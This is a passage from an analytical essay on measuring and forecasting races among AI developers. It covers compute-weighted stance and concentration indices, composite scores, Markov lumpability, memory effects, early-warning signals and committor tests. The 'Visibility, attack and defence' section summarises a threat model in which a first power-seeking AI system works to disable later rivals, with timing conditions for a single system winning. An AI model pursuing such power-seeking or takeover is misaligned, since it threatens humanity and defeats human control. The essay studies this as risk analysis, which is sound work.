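$R$, the measure of behaviour, and $H$, the measure of hardware, overlap if the weights in $R$ are compute shares, because a single transfer of chips then changes both. Suppose A acquires two-thirds of D's compute, so that A's share rises from 0.40 to 0.48 and D's falls from 0.12 to 0.04. $H$ rises from 0.266 to 0.323, and $R$ rises from 0.689 to 0.737 even though none of the five developers has become more or less cautious.

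To separate the two effects, write $R$ as the plain mean stance $\bar s$ plus a correction:

$$R = \sum_i c_i s_i = \bar s + \sum_i \Big(c_i - \frac1n\Big)(s_i - \bar s).$$

The correction is $n$ times the covariance of share and stance. In the running example it is 0.069, which raises $R$ from the plain mean of 0.62 to 0.689. A contributes 0.056 because it is larger and hastier than average, and D contributes 0.026 because it is smaller and more cautious. B and C subtract a little. When A takes over D's chips, the mean stays at 0.62 and the correction grows to 0.117, so the whole rise in $R$ comes from the transfer of compute.

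Economists use the same split for productivity, which can rise because firms improve or because customers move to better firms. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) extends it to firms that enter or leave the market. An entrant's contribution is its share multiplied by the gap between its productivity and the average of the surviving firms at the same date. If a sixth developer with a stance of 1 acquires 10% of all compute and the other five keep their relative shares, $R$ rises by $0.1 \times (1 - 0.689) = 0.031$, while $H$ falls to 0.225. Older methods compared entrants with an average that included the earlier period, which mismeasured the contribution of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000.

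$H$ also limits how far $R$ can be from the plain mean. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the stances and $\rho$ is the correlation between share and stance, then

$$R - \bar s = \rho\,\sigma_s\sqrt{nH - 1}.$$

With equal shares, the square root is zero and the two averages are equal. In the example, the gap can be at most 0.12. As compute centralises, $R$ approaches the leader's stance. If A had 80% of the compute and the others kept their proportions, $R$ would be 0.83. With 95%, it would be 0.88, close to A's 0.9, and the other developers' stances would barely affect it.

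A forecaster who reports $H$ should therefore report the plain mean and the correction separately, not just their sum. Like the maximum stance, the plain mean should include only developers above some minimum size.

### Races with the same R and H

If the five compute shares stay the same and the stances of A to E change to 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, $R$ is still 0.689 and $H$ is still 0.2658. But the leader is now moderate, and B, the runner-up, is racing at nearly full speed. The table also includes a race with stances of 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, in which the plain mean matches the original as well.

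| Summary | Hasty leader (running example) | Moderate leader, hasty rival | Fairly hasty leader, hasty rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, weighted by compute | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| $H$ | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| Plain mean stance | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Correction | 0.069 | −0.031 | 0.069 |
| Leader's stance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Runner-up's stance | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Splitting $R$ distinguishes the running example from the race with the moderate leader but not from the race in the last column, so the forecaster needs to know who holds which stance.

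These races could end differently because a pause depends on the leading developer, A. If A is hasty, it would keep pushing the frontier forward even if B stopped entirely. If A is moderate, it could hold the frontier back for a while, but only by letting B catch up.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rival does after catching up, as in the two-firm example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Until then, the compute, the stances and the gap are the same whether the rival will hold the safe pace or race on, and a forecaster could not tell which it will do even from a perfect record of conduct. The forecaster might learn more from what the rival has committed itself to do once it is level, and whether it could easily back out.

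### What else to measure

The obvious addition is the leader's margin over the runner-up. Measured in compute share, it is 0.15 in all three races, but measuring it in months is more useful because a lead gives a developer time. The catch-up formula for compute shares puts A about six months ahead of B. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that built a set of AI scenarios for policymakers, calls a developer a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. It reasons that such a lead gives the developer more time to work on alignment and makes it easier for governments to intervene. It also asks whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, since a wider American lead might ease the pressure for an arms race. These thresholds define scenarios rather than measure current leads.

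However, the same margin can have different effects on behaviour. In the restraint equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader pauses only if capabilities aren't too far ahead of safety. Otherwise, waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm exposed to disaster for too long, so it keeps racing.

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the effect of a lead depended on what the leading player had just done. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 0.74. If the leading player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each step multiplied them by about 1.2. The evidence is weak, because the first effect loses statistical significance when the regression leaves out the player's opening move. But it suggests that the same six-month lead might make a cautious developer more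 cautious and a hasty one hastier.

That is a good reason to report the leader's stance alongside the margin. Doing so takes almost no extra work, because anyone who calculates $R$ has already scored that stance. One can then replace $R$ with two numbers, the leader's stance and the compute-weighted average of everyone else's. These are 0.9 and 0.55 in the running example and 0.5 and 0.82 in the race with the moderate leader. The drawback is that the leader's stance jumps whenever a new developer takes the lead, and forecasters may not know who is leading. A mistake about who leads would matter little at the moment, though, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are so close in both compute and stance.

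The leader's margin measures only the gap to the runner-up. For misuse, the more important lag is the time until everyone can get a capability, which often happens when a company publishes the weights of a model that has it. The Centre for Future Generations counts open-weight models as powerful if developers trained them with more than $10^{27}$ operations. It expects such models to make large-scale misuse much more likely and to limit how far ahead any single developer can get. A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, but a lag between models doesn't. Researchers can measure the lag on a set of tasks by counting the months from when the best closed model first passes each task to when an open-weight model does. The lag will vary by task, so the spread is worth reporting along with the median.

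### Visibility, attack and defence

How quickly rivals can see each other's progress is harder to measure, but it may matter more for agreements than anything in $R$ or $H$. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a formula for the longest deployment delay at which a truce can hold. With the profit and discount rates from the paper's own example, a safety threshold that advances at half the racing speed, and a constant hazard, that delay is 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Raising the hazard by half therefore lengthens the maximum delay almost sevenfold. One time unit is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, which multiplies its profit by about 7 if its rival stands still. A forecaster could estimate the actual delay from the dates on which companies finish training and release their models, when they disclose both.

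More visibility isn't always safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, ask in a draft paper whether the future will belong to one superintelligent AI system or to several, which they call the polarity problem. They assume that the first powerful, power-seeking system wants to disable any later one. Let $AT$ be the time it needs to prepare an attack, $DT$ the time the second system needs to prepare a defence, and $LT$ the time by which the second system lags behind. Both systems need the same takeoff time $TT$ before they can do either. The first attack can come at $TT + AT$ and the first defence at $LT + TT + DT$. Takeoff time cancels out, and a single system wins if

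$$AT < LT + DT.$$

Attackers have a built-in advantage here because the defender has to make up its lag as well as prepare. The outcome can also be very sensitive to the lag. In one of the paper's examples, attack takes 30 days on average, defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 3 (the paper gives no units, so days are assumed here). The probability that a single system wins is about 0.3%. It would be 50% if the average lag were 27 days, and 99.7% if it were 39. Neither $R$ nor $H$ includes anything that would reflect this difference.

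In a later version of the model, each system decides whether to attack, and it attacks when it is confident that it is ahead. A system that is unsure has less reason to attack, because its attack is less likely to succeed and it is more likely to need a defence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a different danger, the failure of a truce, and there hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead unseen. A forecaster should therefore record the visibility of progress as a separate number and not assume in advance that more of it lowers the risk.

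The polarity model also makes $H$ harder to interpret. In that model, each additional system is one more that the attacker has to defeat, so a single winner becomes less likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several systems would be safer for humanity than one, though they concede that people could become collateral damage in endless conflict between the systems. In Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more developers mean more risk on the way to powerful AI. A low $H$ could therefore make an accident more likely while reducing the chance that anyone ends up with all the power.

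Of the three times, only the lag is close to measurable today. The best evidence on attack and defence comes from computer security. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a system, they will rarely find the same one, so the attacker has the advantage unless the defender has the resources to find nearly all the flaws. Researchers could track how long it takes to exploit and to repair newly discovered flaws, but applying those times to a contest between superintelligent systems would be highly speculative. For now, attack and defence times are better suited to scenario analysis than to a regular set of indicators.

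### Choosing among the candidates

Adding all of these numbers would bring the summary back towards the sixty it was meant to replace. It is better to start with the variables that most affect a model's answer to the question at hand, remove any that duplicate others, and add another only if it improves the summary enough to justify making it longer.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or safety research. It cut them to nine by requiring causal independence, which ruled out parameters that act mainly through another parameter or result mainly from one. It dropped chip shortages because they matter mostly by delaying automated AI research, and job losses because they depend largely on what AI systems can do. Nine yes-or-no parameters still give 512 combinations, which the team reduced to about ten types of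 scenario by discarding implausible or less relevant ones.

The nine parameters aren't fully independent, though. If one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, the American lead over China can't be narrow unless that developer is Chinese or international. The team also ruled out combining an escalating US–China race with no automated AI research. A forecaster might want to keep some of the parameters that act through others, because a chip shortage, for example, shows up before the slowdown it causes.

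A summary variable is redundant if it can be calculated from the others. Anyone who knows the leader's share, the leader's stance and the average stance of the rest can calculate $R$, so reporting it as well adds no information. A variable can also look redundant because of the particular races sampled. If the largest developer is also the hastiest in every simulated race, $R$ and the leader's stance will rise and fall together, and one of them will look unnecessary even though it would add information in a real race with a moderate leader.

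For the rest, the test is whether a number improves predictions for races that were not used to fit the forecasting rule. Suppose a set of simulated races all have the same $R$ and $H$, but half have a hasty leader and half a moderate one. An agreement follows in 20% of the races with a hasty leader and 60% of those with a moderate one. A rule that uses only $R$ and $H$ has to forecast 40% every time. Its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0), is 0.24. Adding the leader's stance lowers this to 0.20. With 300 held-out races, the standard error of the improvement is about 0.01, so the gain is clearly real. With 30, it would be about 0.03, which is too large to tell whether the gain is real.

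An extra variable almost never worsens the fit to the data used for fitting, so a better fit there doesn't show that the variable is needed. The forecaster has to fit the rule on some races and test it on others, because months from the same race resemble each other and a rule fitted on one will look good on another. If the forecaster tries fifty candidate variables on the same held-out races, a few will pass by luck, so the final choice has to be tested on races that haven't been used yet.

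In Fernández Domingos and Han's regressions, a player's own previous move did little to help predict their next one once the rival's previous move and the players' positions were included. This suggests that a player's own previous move could be dropped, but they judged its contribution by statistical significance in the data they had fitted, so the result would still need a held-out test.

### Letting the data choose

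Principal component analysis is a common shortcut. It replaces a set of correlated variables with uncorrelated combinations, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for, and many analysts keep only the first one or two. But the combinations that account for the most variation can leave out a variable that matters. For example, an analyst might have four variables, scaled to the same variance. Three measure developers' size in different ways, with correlations of 0.9, and the fourth is the delay before rivals notice a breach, which is unrelated to size. The first component accounts for 70% of the variation but gives the delay a weight of zero. If the survival of an agreement depends on the delay, an analyst who keeps only that component has discarded the information needed to predict it.

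Sample size is another obstacle. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises against such methods when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, and warns that they can hide groupings among the cases. Both warnings apply to a handful of AI developers split between two countries.

Researchers who simulate molecules have the same problem, since a molecule's largest movements may have nothing to do with the reaction they are studying. They call their summaries collective variables, and increasingly train neural networks to find them. A network trained to compress the full state and reconstruct it will mainly capture whatever varies most, as principal components do. One trained to predict the state some time later will mainly capture what changes slowly. A network can also learn the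 committor, the probability of reaching one specified outcome before another, which comes closest to what a forecaster wants. Any of these networks would need thousands of simulated AI races and could learn only how the simulator behaves. A learned summary is still useful as a benchmark, because if it predicts much better than $R$, $H$ and the leader's stance do, those three variables leave out something important.

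### Fusing everything into one score

Once there are five or six numbers, someone will want to combine them into one. The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for doing so. The first six are to define the concept, select data, fill gaps, study how the indicators relate, put them on a common scale, and weight and combine them. The last four are to test how much the result depends on those choices, trace the result back to its components, compare it with other measures, and present it.

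The common scale can matter as much as the weights. Suppose a builder gives $R$ and $H$ equal weight but first rescales $H$ so that its observed range, say 0.2 to 0.3, runs from 0 to 1. A change in $H$ then moves the score ten times as much as an equal change in $R$.

Adding indicators also lets a good value on one make up for a bad value on another. If the score is the plain average of $R$ and $H$, an all-out race between five equal developers ($R = 0.9$, $H = 0.2$) scores 0.55, and so does a cautious near-monopoly ($R = 0.3$, $H = 0.8$). Multiplying the indicators would give the two cases different scores, but one would still have to decide whether a higher $H$ should raise or lower the score. That depends on whether one is more worried about an accident or about a single winner.

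The handbook contrasts most composites with gross domestic product, which weights unlike goods by their relative prices. An AI race has no prices for converting visibility into months of lead. Chatham House describes an index of governments' readiness for AI that also lacked such prices. The consultancy Oxford Insights gave the index's ten indicators equal weight, so having an AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use. Seven of the ten came from other indexes, which makes it hard to know what the total measures. A score built from compute-weighted $R$ and $H$ would have a similar fault on a small scale, because it would count A's purchase of D's chips twice.

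The proposed AI Power Disparity Index handles this more carefully. It treats power as a relation between two actors and allows for dimensions that may not be comparable. Alongside any total, it would include a profile of each actor, an assessment of each pair and a written report. Its expert panel would answer anonymously over several rounds, which guards against one member dominating, but agreement about weights isn't evidence that the weights predict anything.

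A composite score published with its components may be good enough for starting a public discussion. The OECD handbook notes that people find one number easier to follow than a long list, and that it attracts attention from the press and policymakers. For forecasting, separate numbers are better. The plain mean stance, $H$, the leader's stance, its margin in months and the delay before rivals notice a breach fit on one line, and a reader can see which has changed.

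A single score also makes it easy to rank countries, and Chatham House reports that many states have made it a policy to rise in the AI rankings. Some indexes actively encourage states to treat AI policy as a race. If a published race score rewarded a longer lead, governments would have another reason to push their developers to go faster.

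## Testing whether the summary predicts its own future

A five-number summary helps a forecaster only if next quarter's numbers depend on this quarter's and not on anything the summary omits. This condition is called closure. The index $x + 3y$ met it exactly in Richardson's two-developer equations, but those equations are deterministic. If developers' choices are partly random, two races with the same summary can diverge by chance alone, so closure has to be defined in terms of probabilities.

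### When two states can share a group

A Markov chain is a model that jumps between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A summary sorts the states into groups, one for each value of the summary. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when the groups form a Markov chain of their own, a property called lumpability. Two states $x$ and $x'$ may share a group only if, for every group $B$,

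$$P(x \to B) = P(x' \to B),$$

where $P(x \to B)$ is the total probability of moving from $x$ to any state in $B$. The two states may lead to different members of $B$, as long as the totals agree. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates the theorem with the weather in the Land of Oz, which is always sun, rain or snow. Swapping rain and snow leaves every probability unchanged, so one can merge them into "bad weather" and forecast the sun just as well.

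*Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states, as a summary does, typically destroys the Markov property. A small invented race shows how. It has one leader and two followers, each either restrained or racing, and a developer that starts racing never stops. At each step, a restrained developer starts racing with probability 0.1, plus 0.3 if the leader is already racing, plus 0.1 for each follower already racing.

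The obvious summary is the number of racers. Suppose only one developer is racing. If it is the leader, each follower joins with probability 0.4, so the expected number of racers at the next step is $1 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.8$. If it is a follower, the other two developers each join with probability 0.2, and the expected number is 1.4.

| Racing now | One racer next | Two next | Three next | Expected number |
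|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| One follower only | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| Leader and one follower | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both followers | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The first two rows have the same count but different chances, and so do the last two. The count therefore fails.

The leader's status and the number of racing followers together make a summary that works, because it merges only states that differ in which follower is racing, and the followers are interchangeable. Here it reduces the number of states only from eight to six, but with nine followers under the same rules it would reduce the number from 1,024 to 20.

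The plain count would also work if a racing leader added only 0.1, like any other developer. *Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) examines when a sum over many units is itself a Markov chain. A count or an equally weighted average works for AI developers only if they are nearly interchangeable, and OpenAI and Mistral are not.

A bad summary can also pass the test by accident. If the leader always starts racing first, a count of one means the leader is racing and a count of two means the leader and a follower are, so the count predicts its own future. According to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), a grouping that breaks Kemeny and Snell's condition must lose the Markov property for some starting distributions but may keep it for others. A modeller who tests a summary on simulated races should therefore start them from many states, including ones that seem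 unlikely.

The condition is better for checking a summary than for finding one, because a search might have to test every way of grouping the states. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states and 115,975 ways to group ten. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) shortens the search by looking for eigenvectors with equal entries for all the states in a group. But this method needs the full table of transition probabilities, which nobody has for the AI industry.

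### Memory

When a summary leaves out something important, its past values help predict its next one. Suppose all three developers start out restrained and then exactly one begins to race. That developer is the leader with probability 1/3, and the expected number of racers at the next step is 1.53. If the count then stays at one for four more steps, the lone racer is probably a follower, since a racing leader would most likely have prompted another developer to race by then. The probability that it is the leader falls to 5%, and the expected number of racers at the next step falls to 1.42, even though the count is still one.

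The physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig showed that this happens in general. Ma, Wang and E (2018), in *Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems*, derive their result for a linear system in a few lines. Let $x$ be the summary and $y$ a variable it leaves out, with

$$\dot x = -ax + by, \qquad \dot y = cx - dy.$$

Solve the second equation for $y$ and put the answer into the first:

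$$\dot x(t) = -a\,x(t) + bc\int_0^t e^{-d(t-s)}\,x(s)\,ds + b\,e^{-dt}\,y(0).$$

The first term depends on the present value of the summary. The integral is the memory, a weighted sum of all the summary's past values. The last term comes from the unknown starting value of $y$, and Ma and his co-authors treat it as noise.

How much the memory matters depends on $d$, the rate at which $y$ settles. Say $x$ is the race index, measured from some baseline, and $y$ is how alarmed developers are about their rivals. If alarm settles at a rate of 12 a year, last quarter's index has only 5% of today's weight. If $y$ is instead the stock of data-centre contracts, which might settle at a rate of 1 a year, last quarter's index has 78% of today's weight, and the index from a year ago has 37%.

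In the fast case the integral is close to $(c/d)\,b\,x(t)$, so it depends only on the current value of $x$. This is the same elimination as in Haken's model. A left-out variable is harmless if it settles much faster than the summary changes and the value it settles to depends only on the summary.

However, a memory term that looks small may still be needed. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) reports cases in which the term was tiny but simulations without it went wrong.

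With enough data, a summary's past values can replace the variables it leaves out almost completely. Ma and colleagues simulated the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaotic motion, with 256 components, and then kept only 16. Given the last 20 steps of the reduced system, a neural network predicted the contribution of the dropped components with an error of about 1% on data it hadn't trained on. But the network trained on about a million snapshots, while scoring the AI race every quarter since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 would have produced about fifteen.

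### How fast the lead, compute and stances move

Whether the forecaster can leave out the leader's identity depends on how quickly the lead changes. The best data come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the index between then and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Of these models, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

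The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. The count is right for models but too high for companies, because OpenAI often beat its own record. A later table from Epoch AI, with slightly revised scores, also lists 17 record-setting models after GPT-4 up to June 2026, though not quite the same ones. In that table, the record passes from one company to another only nine times. OpenAI held it on about 80% of the days from the end of February 2024 to June 9, 2026, and each of its last three spells lasted six or seven months. The median spell for a company was about eleven weeks.

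The leading model changes quickly, but the leading company often doesn't, and the stance belongs to the company. A six-month spell in the lead is too long for a quarterly index to average out, which is a reason to keep the leader's stance in the summary.

Some of the changes in the lead may not be real. In the later table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 takes the record in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but both scores have 90% intervals about six points wide. In the earlier version, Fable 5 was just behind, at 161.0 against 161.3. Epoch says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The lead has continued to move between the two companies since then. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record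 of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Eight days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched it.

When two developers are this close, which one appears to be ahead is mostly noise, so a summary that switches to the new leader's stance at every record would jump for no good reason. Weighting each developer's stance by the probability that the developer is ahead would make the summary steadier.

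The distribution of compute changes more slowly, but it can still shift noticeably within a quarter. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch estimated earlier, about 26% of the chips at the end of a quarter arrived during that quarter. If developer A in the running example then gets 60% of the new chips instead of its usual 40%, and the others split the rest in their old proportions, $H$ rises from 0.266 to 0.292 in three months. $H$ moves slowly only as long as new chips are divided among owners in roughly the same way as the old ones.

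Announced stances can change faster than that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the frontier in September 2026. By early December, Zvi's *AI #197* was covering a second essay, with steps Anthropic had taken on its own, and OpenAI's decision to allow some form of embedded outside evaluators. Conduct probably changes more slowly than announcements, which is another reason to score the two separately.

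Summaries and details do not divide cleanly into slow and fast variables. Stances can change within a quarter, while a company's lead can last more than two quarters, so a race index may well move faster than the variables it leaves out. Any difference in speed may also be temporary if *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) is right that artificial general intelligence would compress timescales.

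### A regression test

A practical way to test closure is to see whether extra information improves the forecast. Start with a rule that predicts the next change in $R$ and in $H$ from their present values:

$$R_{t+1} - R_t = f(R_t, H_t) + \text{error}, \qquad H_{t+1} - H_t = g(R_t, H_t) + \text{error}.$$

The next step is to fit a second rule that also uses last quarter's values, $R_{t-1}$ and $H_{t-1}$, and a third that adds omitted variables such as the leader's stance, its margin and the delay before rivals notice a breach. The three rules' errors are then compared on races that were not used to fit them.

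If the second rule does better, the summary is missing something, even if nobody has guessed what. The third rule helps to identify it. If past values stop helping once the rule includes the leader's stance, they were probably standing in for that stance. An omitted variable can also help when past values don't, because it has not yet affected $R$ or $H$. For example, a secret breach of an agreement would not show up in either during its first month.

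Predicting changes rather than levels is important because $R$ rarely moves far in a quarter. If the target is the level, a rule that forecasts next quarter's $R$ to equal this quarter's will look accurate, and the extra variables will seem to add nothing.

Errors in scoring cause the opposite mistake. If the true $R$ is constant and each quarter's score has an independent error of 0.1, a score higher than the last few will probably be followed by a lower one. Past scores therefore improve the forecast, even though the true $R$ has no memory. In a simulation, the modeller can repeat the test with the true stances to see whether the improvement disappears.

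Squared errors can also miss a failure of closure, because Kemeny and Snell's condition applies to all the probabilities and not just to the average. One race might be certain to stay at its present $R$, while another with the same $R$ and $H$ is equally likely to go up or down by 0.2, so both have an expected change of zero. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) gives a version of the test that catches this by using entropy to measure uncertainty. Closure holds if knowing the full state today would not reduce the uncertainty about tomorrow's summary. For the race with a single racer, which is the leader with probability 1/3, the uncertainty about the next count is 1.30 bits, and knowing who the racer is reduces it to 1.24. The paper also covers summaries that become closed when a few of their past values are added, but it describes these as rare too.

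Even a serious failure can be hard to detect from one-step forecasts. In the same situation, a forecast based only on the count has a mean squared error of 0.41, and knowing who is racing lowers it to 0.37. That improvement would take roughly 200 observations to reach twice its standard error, or about fifty years of quarterly data. Yet the expected time until all three developers are racing is 3.1 steps if the lone racer is the leader and 5.1 if it is a follower.

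The modeller should therefore also run the fitted rule for several steps, feeding each prediction into the next, and compare the result with the simulated races. The length of a step also matters, because a variable that settles within a month could spoil weekly forecasts without harming quarterly ones.

Fifteen quarters of data from the real AI race are too few to fit even the simplest of the three rules with any confidence. They can still provide evidence against a rule that came from a simulation, if its forecasts keep missing in the same direction.

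### Early warnings and silent catastrophes

Closure also bears on whether a forecaster can see a sudden change coming. A system near a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) explains why this leaves a trace. When recovery is slow, the system's present state looks more like its recent past, so the correlation between one value and the next (the lag-1 autocorrelation) goes up. Disturbances also pile up before they fade, which raises the variance. If each value is $\alpha$ times the last one plus a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the series is

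$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1 - \alpha^2}.$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance goes from $1.3\sigma^2$ to $5.3\sigma^2$.

These signs may not show up in $R$, because they appear only in the right variable. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) demonstrated this in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, using a model of a predator that eats adult prey but not juveniles. They raised the predators' death rate step by step until the predators suddenly died out, and at each step they recorded how much the three populations fluctuated. There was no warning in the predators or the adult prey, whichever population the random disturbances affected. There was a warning in the juveniles, but only if the disturbances affected the juveniles alone or all three populations independently. When the disturbances affected only the adults, or all three populations in the same way, there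 was no warning in any population, and the autocorrelations even fell. They call such collapses silent catastrophes.

This is because the slowing down happens only in the direction of the system's dominant eigenvector, which in this model points almost exactly along the juvenile axis. Fishery managers often count only the older fish, so they could easily miss the one available signal.

An average of stances can be blind in the same way. Take two developers whose deviations from a common baseline follow

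$$\dot x = -x - ky, \qquad \dot y = -y - kx,$$

with time in years. Here a slowdown by one tempts the other to speed up, and $k$ is the strength of the temptation. The average deviation shrinks at a rate of $1 + k$, while the gap $x - y$ shrinks at a rate of $1 - k$. When $k$ passes 1 the gap starts to grow, and one developer races ahead as the other drops back. The table shows what happens on the way there if independent random shocks hit the two developers.

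| | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average (first column = 1) | 1 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the gap (first column = 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Autocorrelation of the average, one quarter apart | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Autocorrelation of the gap, one quarter apart | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Someone who watched only $R$ would conclude that the race was becoming more stable. If the shocks hit both developers equally, as a chip shortage might, even the gap would show nothing, because the shocks wouldn't disturb it.

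Falling variance can also be a warning. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and colleagues, 2019) describes systems in which the range of stable states narrows before the change, so recovery gets faster and both variance and autocorrelation drop. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) looked for rises in both statistics in a five-variable model of cloud cover, but autocorrelation never rose before the tipping point, and variance rose only in the cloud fraction. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) concludes that a lack of clear signals is not evidence that a system is far from a transition.

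False alarms are also common, particularly when researchers look back at systems known to have collapsed. A run of bad luck can make a system collapse even if it was not losing stability beforehand. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that the run itself raises variance and autocorrelation just before the collapse, so the record appears to contain a warning. If a truce between AI developers collapsed after a string of chance events, an analyst would probably find "early warnings" in $R$ afterwards.

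Fifteen quarterly scores are too few to show whether the gap's autocorrelation is really rising. It rises by only 0.09 in the table, and the standard error of an autocorrelation from that many scores is about 0.26. Early-warning statistics are more useful in simulated races, where a modeller can raise a control parameter slowly towards a known tipping point and see which candidate variable recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If the gap between two developers slows down in this way and $R$ doesn't, the gap is the order parameter for that transition.

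## Testing whether the summary predicts outcomes and the effects of policy

Closure concerns the summary's next value, but most people who follow an AI race want to know how it ends. Suppose the question is whether the developers will sign an agreement to slow down before one of them causes a serious accident. The probability $p(X)$ that the agreement comes first, starting from full state $X$, is called the committor. Chemical physicists use it to study rare events, such as two ions pairing in water. A summary is good enough to predict the ending if all full states with the same summary value have about the same committor.

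### The committor test

The test needs a simulator that can restart from any full state. A modeller runs many simulated races and picks, say, 50 full states in which the summary has almost the same value. From each of these states, the modeller restarts 100 simulations with fresh random events and records the fraction that reach an agreement before an accident. The modeller then plots the 50 fractions as a histogram.

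One narrow peak supports the summary, because the chance of an agreement is then about the same in all 50 states. Two peaks, for example at 0.1 and 0.9, refute it. The mean could be 0.5 in both cases, so checking the average would miss the problem. Checking calibration would miss it too, because a forecaster who gave every race a 50% chance of an agreement would be well calibrated if half of them ended in one.

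Some spread comes from chance alone. With $N$ runs from a state, the standard error of the fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which is 0.05 for 100 runs at a probability of 0.5. If the 50 fractions have a standard deviation of 0.07 around 0.5, the true committors have one of about $\sqrt{0.07^2 - 0.05^2} = 0.05$.

In the three-developer race from the closure test, a racing leader draws the others in more strongly than a racing follower does. The race is small enough to work out exactly. This version adds an invented rule: at the start of each step, unless all three developers are already racing, there is a 0.2 probability that they sign an agreement that ends the race. The committor is the probability that they sign before all three are racing.

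It is easiest to work backwards. If the leader and one follower are racing, the last developer holds out for another step with probability 0.5, so

$$p = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5\,p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \tfrac13.$$

If only the leader is racing, then with no agreement both followers hold out with probability 0.36 and exactly one joins with probability 0.48:

$$p = 0.2 + 0.8\,\big(0.36\,p + 0.48 \times \tfrac13\big), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = 0.46.$$

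| Racing now | Number of racers | Probability of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One follower only | 1 | 0.62 |
| Leader only | 1 | 0.46 |
| Both followers | 2 | 0.45 |
| Leader and one follower | 2 | 0.33 |

The number of racers fails the test because states with one racer have different committors, 0.46 and 0.62. With 100 runs per state, the two peaks would overlap, and a modeller might mistake them for one broad peak. With 400 runs, the standard error drops to about 0.025 and the peaks separate. The table also shows nearly the same committor when the leader races alone as when both followers race, so those two states are almost equivalent for predicting this outcome, although they have different numbers of racers.

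The modeller should test the summary at values where the outcome is still uncertain. If nearly every race with a certain value ends in an accident, any summary will pass the test there. Some simulated races may also continue without reaching an agreement or an accident, so the simulation needs a deadline and a third outcome, "neither", with its own probability.

### Putting a number on the loss

Information theory offers a single figure for how much a summary discards. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is

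$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Suppose the full states behind one value of the summary have committors $p_k$ and occur with frequencies $\pi_k$. Someone who knows only the summary faces the average probability $\bar p = \sum_k \pi_k p_k$, so the information lost is

$$L = h(\bar p) - \sum_k \pi_k\, h(p_k).$$

If a summary merges two equally likely states with committors of 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. Knowing the state would reduce this to 0.47 bits, so the summary loses 0.53 bits. The remaining 0.47 bits are due to chance, and no summary could remove them.

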